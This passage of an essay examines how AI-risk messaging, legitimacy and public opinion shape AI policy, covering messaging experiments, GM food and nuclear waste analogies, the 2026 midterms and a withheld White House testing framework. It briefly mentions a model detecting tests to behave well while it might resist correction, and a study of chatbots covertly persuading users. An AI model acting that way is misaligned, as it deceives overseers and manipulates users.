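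The researchers cite Google searches as evidence of what people do, as opposed to what they say. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but at a very low level, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after reports that a 16-year-old named Adam Raine had died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot. Those reports also led people to search for "AI regulation", which the extinction warning had not done. People look up whatever is in the news, so the searches partly measure how newspapers covered the two stories.

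These findings are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's because the two teams asked different questions. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of ending humanity, but a person can believe that and still feel that a message about children gives them a better reason to write to a senator. Johanna's experiment found the same gap among people who answered both kinds of question. Campaigners might sensibly choose one message to convince the public of the risk and another to collect petition signatures quickly. Engagious tried to combine the two approaches, starting with jobs, children and privacy, then moving to the Hugging Face incident and finally to catastrophe. It reports that this order worked with men and women of both ideologies, but it doesn't seem to have tested any other order.

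The ranking may also have changed, since respondents chose between these messages nine months before the break-ins of summer 2026. If the extinction message did badly because it sounded like fiction, a message that began with a real incident might do better now.

### Concrete scenarios and ordinary life

If abstract warnings fail because people can't picture them, a detailed scenario might help. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two studies in which participants worked with an AI system to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect them personally. The system supplied the plot and the physical details, and participants added their own point of view and feelings. This made the risks feel closer, including to people who disliked AI.

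The details also gave people something to reject. One scenario included a wait of exactly 14 months, which helped participants imagine the consequences but led some to dispute the number. In the other study, some rejected the scale of the event. Added detail can make a story seem more believable than it should, an error known as the conjunction fallacy, but here it sometimes made the story less believable. A writer who describes how AI might take over has to choose between a story too vague to picture and one with dates that readers may call absurd or that may turn out to be wrong.

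A message that works in an experiment may have much less effect outside it, where people aren't paid to read to the end. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) measured the difference for chatbots. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change people's minds about politics shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to about 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion during ordinary use shifted them by 0.034, or about one point. In everyday life, people seldom give a chatbot the chance to argue about politics.

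Warnings about extinction probably also have less effect when people can ignore them, although chatbots differ from newspapers, and political views may be harder to shift than views on AI, which many people have hardly thought about. Participants in experiments on these warnings had to look at them, and some had to pass a test on them. In the spring of 2023, anyone could skip the front pages about Hinton and the extinction statement, and daily worry about AI barely changed.

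## From public worry to policy that people accept as legitimate

The messaging experiments measured whether people became more worried or more willing to sign a petition. A law requires more of people, because it will cost some of them money, delay products that others want and bind those who opposed it. A policy is legitimate when people accept it as rightful, including those who would have chosen otherwise.

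### A say, a fair procedure and a result

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, where people may accept a policy because they had a say in it, from "output" legitimacy, where they may accept it because it works. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on what officials do between hearing the public and announcing a decision. People may put up with a policy they dislike if officials followed fair rules, gave their reasons and let outsiders check the work.

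Some of the best-known evidence comes from Chicago, where the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in 1984 about their dealings with the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the authorities legitimate said they broke fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and this belief predicted compliance better than fear of punishment did. Whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on whether they thought police officers and judges had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

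In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues, an experimenter set students a target before they began a task. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late still thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did. A government could therefore gain some acceptance by holding hearings after it has decided, and people may feel consulted when they had no influence.

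### What 86% of Americans supported

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and only 9% opposed them.

The public would have a say in such standards if elected legislators held hearings before writing the law and could later amend or repeal it. The procedure would be fair if inspectors applied the same tests to every company, published their reasons and did not depend on the companies for money or their next job. The standards would work if models that passed were safer than models that failed. Testers can check whether a model helps a novice break into a network, but they can't yet reliably check whether it would later resist correction, because it may detect the test and behave well. A certificate could therefore reassure people without protecting them, which would be worse than having no certificate.

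The 86% is good evidence that most people wanted legislators to vote for standards. But respondents were only agreeing with one sentence, and nobody asked how much they cared. In June only 6% of voters had put AI among their two most important issues, and the veto of SB 1047 had already shown that a governor can reject an AI bill most voters like without political harm.

The question did mention slower development, but that was a mild trade-off for most respondents, since 77% in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. A question with harder trade-offs would have mentioned a medicine that arrives two years later, a Chinese company taking the lead, or the end of powerful models that anyone can download for free. Support would probably fall, though nobody knows by how much.

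The word "independent" also doesn't specify who would do the inspecting. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 57% were confident, which suggests that confidence depends partly on who is president. In an earlier Fox poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found little agreement on who should regulate it, so people who want oversight may still reject every proposed regulator.

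American standards would not bind developers abroad, either. In May 2026, voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act independently (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. A treaty on superintelligence would therefore have much less support to build on than the 86% suggests.

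### Why more information did not produce agreement

Critics gave the name "deficit model" to the belief that people reject a technology or ignore a danger because they lack information, and that more information will produce agreement. In 1985 a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, urged scientists to explain their work, partly because it thought public hostility or indifference to science was harming industry.

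The sociologist Brian Wynne found his best example of what the model misses in the following year. Rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June 1986 the government restricted sheep sales for three weeks, and its scientists expected the contamination to fall in that time, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The scientists had assumed that caesium would behave as it does in clay, which binds it, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills it kept passing into the grass. They also penned sheep on small plots for an experiment, although farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens. They abandoned the experiment after the farmers proved right.

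Those farmers knew less about radiation than the scientists did, but more about sheep and hills. They were distrustful because they had watched confident people get things wrong, so a leaflet about caesium would not have restored their trust.

In surveys, knowledge affects people's attitudes less than the model predicts. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable to it. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 Americans and found that those with the best grasp of science and numbers disagreed most with one another about climate change, along the usual cultural lines.

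People on both sides of the AI debate rely on a deficit model, which blames public disagreement on a lack of information. Some people in the industry think the public fears AI because it doesn't understand the technology, and some advocates think the public ignores the risk of extinction because it hasn't heard the argument. Severin Field's experiment gives advocates reason to doubt this, since a passage by Stuart Russell changed few experts' minds. Information can still make a difference, as the 400-word news articles did. But people also consider who is giving them the information, who profits, and whether anyone would listen if they said no.

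Leaving the decision to experts is also risky. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite research on other technologies which found that experts were particularly tolerant of risks from their own discipline. A debate limited to experts may therefore exclude the people who see the most danger. The researchers recommend that governments work as hard to make AI governance trustworthy as to make AI itself trustworthy.

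### Genetically modified food in Europe

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. The tins carried a GM label, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well. Shoppers evidently found the idea of GM food tolerable.

In March 1996 the British government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. That autumn American soya arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Soya is used in a large share of processed food, so people could no longer tell whether they were eating GM food or choose to avoid it. By 1999 British supermarkets had dropped their GM tomato purée. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, then required labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content in any ingredient. Since 2015 it has let member countries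 ban the growing of GM crops, and more than half have done so.

Companies and officials often blamed the public's objections on ignorance. Claire Marris, Wynne and colleagues tested that explanation with 55 focus groups in five European countries. Participants did make factual mistakes, but most of their objections didn't depend on those mistakes. They wanted to know who needed these crops, who would profit, and what would happen if the regulators were wrong, as they had been about beef.

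Britain held a public debate called *GM Nation?* in 2003. Anyone could come to the hundreds of meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires, most of them hostile to GM food. Opponents had more reason to turn up, and a separate survey of 1,363 people found that about four in ten were neither for nor against. To see how less committed people would react, the organisers also recruited 77 people who met twice, two weeks apart, and read about the subject in between. Learning more made them see more possible benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries, but it also hardened their worries about the risks and moved them further from agreement with the industry.

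In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no sign that the GM foods on sale were less safe to eat than other foods. European consumers had good reason to distrust the procedure, but they were probably wrong about the danger to their health. The bans may therefore have been bad policy even though the public consented to them.

### Nuclear waste in Nevada and Sweden

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. In hearings that began in 1972, the public learned that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether the emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

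Separating the two jobs did not settle where to put nuclear waste. A 1982 law required the government to compare several sites, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada's politicians fought the project for more than twenty years. The Obama administration stopped it after the government had spent about $15 billion, and the country still has no permanent storage site for its used reactor fuel.

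Sweden's search for a nuclear waste site also began badly. Drilling teams met protesters in the 1980s, so in 1992 the company responsible for the waste began asking municipalities to volunteer. Storuman voted no in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and the company left both. It then investigated municipalities that already had nuclear plants. Östhammar's council said yes in 2020, and the national government approved the site in 2022. Östhammar had a legal veto, and a fund that the nuclear industry pays into paid for the municipality's own review. As in Slovic's study of trust, local power to say no seems to have helped. But Östhammar was used to nuclear jobs, so a veto might not have persuaded Nevada to accept a site.

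Offering people money to accept a risk can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste site. About 51% said they would accept the site. When the interviewer added that the state would compensate every resident, the figure fell to 25%. Some may have taken the payment as a sign that the site was dangerous, and others seem to have stopped thinking of accepting the site as a civic duty.

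### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People can't opt out of a superintelligence that a company trains in another country the way a shopper can avoid a labeled product or a town can refuse a waste site. If the argument for catastrophe is right, one developer's mistake could kill people who never used its products, so individual or local consent would not be enough. Governments would have to consent on their citizens' behalf and then agree with one another.

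AI also differs from GM food and nuclear reactors in what the public hears from insiders. Officials and companies reassured people about those technologies, whereas some of the people building AI say that it may kill everyone. Distrust of the industry made Europeans more afraid of GM crops. Distrust of AI companies can make people more afraid, because they think the companies are reckless, or less afraid, because they think the warnings are advertising.

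Engineers can measure radiation, and a leak from a nuclear waste site starts in one place, but no instrument measures whether an AI model has the right aims. Sweden took thirty years to go from asking municipalities to volunteer to approving a site, while leading AI companies release new models several times a year. A procedure that long would be possible only if AI development slowed first, and the public would have to accept the decision to slow down without thirty years of preparation.

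### Citizens' juries and deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, researchers ask a random sample of people for their opinions, give them balanced material and time to question experts, and then ask again. Opinions can change a lot. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing national policy. Among the Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to leave before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Opinions in a control group changed much less.

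In 2019 two English citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days on whether AI systems should be as accurate as possible or able to explain their decisions, a trade-off that opinion polls rarely get people to consider. Jurors generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. They cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice.

Stanford University ran a much larger forum for Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta, which makes chatbots, had chosen the subject. An organiser can run a fair discussion and still leave out the most important question, such as whether anyone should build a technology at all.

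In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss how to keep online information trustworthy, and 447 took part. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, about 85% supported strict measures against scam advertisements that use AI fakes, such as making platforms verify who pays for them. Parliament passed a law along these lines that summer. Broad agreement is less surprising here than it would be on superintelligence, because fake advertisements are familiar and have obvious victims.

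These AI results record people's views after the discussion, so they show little about how much the discussion changed those views. None of the three forums asked people to weigh a small chance of extinction against the benefits of faster progress. A forum on independent standards could ask its members to do that, and also ask who should carry out inspections and how long a delay they would accept. Its members would be better informed than the 86%, but they would be unelected, so a legislature would still have to decide.

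### May advocates campaign on jobs and children?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages about AI, and those about extinction came last. The paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children. It argues that officials and lobbyists decide the outcome when few people care about an issue. Worried parents and workers could force politicians to deal with AI, and the resulting laws could also reduce the larger dangers.

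Members of a coalition normally support the same policy for different reasons. A nurse worried about her job, a father who distrusts chatbots and a researcher who fears extinction can all want independent inspectors. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and thinks it lets people who disagree deeply live under the same laws. A clean-air act is no less legitimate because some of its supporters cared about asthma and others about forests. The backlash against AI already has unlikely allies, as the title of Janssen (2026), *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, suggests. An advocate who fears extinction may also sincerely worry about jobs.

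The objection is that people consent to what they think they are getting. A mother who backs a law because campaigners said it would protect her son from chatbots has agreed to child protection, but not to delaying research that might have helped her parents. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. A campaign about jobs passes this test if its supporters would still back the law, and wouldn't feel tricked, after learning that the organisers' main fear was extinction.

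By that test, parts of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* are troubling. It recommends stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", right after explaining that such stories lead people to overestimate how often the harm occurs. It also suggests that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. That looks less plausible now, because in a Quinnipiac poll less than a year later, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. In the campaigners' defence, they made their strategy public.

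The AI industry's political groups also run advertisements that never explicitly mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that called a Republican candidate for Congress a "MAGA warrior." It came from American Mission, part of the Leading the Future network, whose backers include a co-founder of OpenAI.

Concealment also has practical drawbacks. Legislators write laws for the danger they have heard about, so a campaign about children may produce age checks on chatbots, and one about jobs may produce grants for retraining. Neither would affect how a company trains its most capable model. And if the job losses never come, support based on the fear of them may disappear just when advocates need it.

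Advocates can fairly begin with jobs and children as long as they believe those harms are real, describe them accurately and say openly that the law is also meant to prevent catastrophe. Engagious's script, which began with everyday concerns and went on to catastrophe, meets that standard.

### False alarms and interested witnesses

A warning can be justified when it is given and still look foolish later. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. It is worth taking if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 5%, the median researcher's figure for extinction, the loss need only be more than 20 times the cost. But 19 times out of 20 the disaster would not have happened anyway, and people will remember what the precaution cost.

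Studies of natural disasters have reached different conclusions about how much past false alarms matter. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more Americans in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied people on the coast of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, found that earlier false alarms had little effect on who evacuated. Perhaps people forgive a false alarm when they can see that the storm was real and went elsewhere. People who warn about AI usually can't point to a similar near miss, so they have more reason to give probabilities, avoid dates and say what evidence would make them less worried.

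AI companies' warnings are awkward because the companies are building the technology they warn about. According to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, executives' talk of job losses and other risks had added to public anxiety. AI companies and their executives also fund much of the political campaigning, including advertisements, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network supports candidates who want binding rules for AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation.

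Anthropic's warnings may still be correct, and a regulator would be foolish to ignore them, because its staff have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't. But a company that wrote the standard its own models had to meet would have a conflict of interest like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Legislators can require the company to hand over its evidence and leave the judgement to someone else.

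### How much AI mattered in November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters had backed guardrails for AI. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill on frontier AI, had an interest in reading the result that way.

The surveys support her only in part. Mills quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal found AI at the bottom of the list of things that drove people's votes. Huang (2026) writes in *美国中期选举*, a report by China's state news agency, that Pew had found AI in the lower half of voters' priorities before the election. In the Associated Press poll covered in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026), those two issues ranked highest. But the exit polls that Gage cites, and those in CBS News' *Data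 centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), seem to support her.

| Survey | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP, reported by PBS News | The most important issue facing the country | Economy about 40%, state of democracy about 30% |
| Cygnal, reported by Mills | What drove their vote | AI 1%, in last place |
| Pew, reported by Huang | The importance of 16 issues | AI 11th, economy first |
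| NBC exit poll, reported by Gage | AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| CBS News exit polls | Data centres as a factor | Major for over half, but not the most crucial issue |

A voter can call AI a major factor and still name the economy when allowed only one answer. The exit polls also asked about data centres, which many people associate with their electricity bills. American networks have usually shared their exit polls, so the last two rows may be one finding. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Both can be right if AI strengthened complaints that voters already had about prices, corruption and the rich.

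Campaign spending doesn't settle the matter. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, and two anti-industry groups tried to defeat ten candidates, all of whom lost. But nine of those ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of its Republicans lost, as one would expect if its spending had made no difference.

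Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence than polls, because they had consequences. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, chose by 86% to 14% to ban data centres, and CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) notes that at least one project there was almost ready to build. On 3 November, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local measures. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, even though they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

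These votes had little to do with extinction. In a March survey by Quinnipiac, 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community; 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use (Texas Scorecard, 2026). At the panel Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry because the world seemed to be "less and less in their control". Researchers who warn of catastrophe also talk about losing control, but they mean control of AI.

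Even so, the measures may slow AI more than any safety law has. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centres. Townspeople who voted about water and noise would then have unintentionally helped to slow a technology that concerns everyone. Their right to decide what gets built next door is hard to dispute, but their votes should not be read as a mandate to stop superintelligence.

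Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law early in 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though Trump would still have to sign it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the winning Democrats to quarrel because they are a varied group and agree on little. A coalition that formed around concerns about jobs, children, electricity bills and extinction will have to decide which of these the law should address.

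### A testing framework that the public may not read

The White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release around the start of August 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the documents and then sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that officials had published neither a list of the companies involved nor any legal basis for the framework, which Congress had not voted on. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US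 AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

On 30 October the government refused to release the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them. Twenty-eight are messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release, one is a draft executive order, and one is the seven-page framework itself. The government said disclosure could gravely damage national security and that some of the material came from confidential customer lists.

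Those are plausible reasons to withhold the names of customers, or the tests themselves if publishing them would help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. They are much weaker reasons to hide who has to submit a model, what counts as failure and who decides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its safety rules but keeps the plans for guarding reactors secret. In its letter, the government said it could not release even part of any record.

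As a result, someone who wants strict testing can't tell whether the framework provides it, and someone who fears favouritism can't rule it out. Reviewers may be doing careful work that makes models safer, but the public can't know. The Office of the National Cyber Director issued the refusal, having proposed its first rules for handling such requests in March. The office affirmed its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public" in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).
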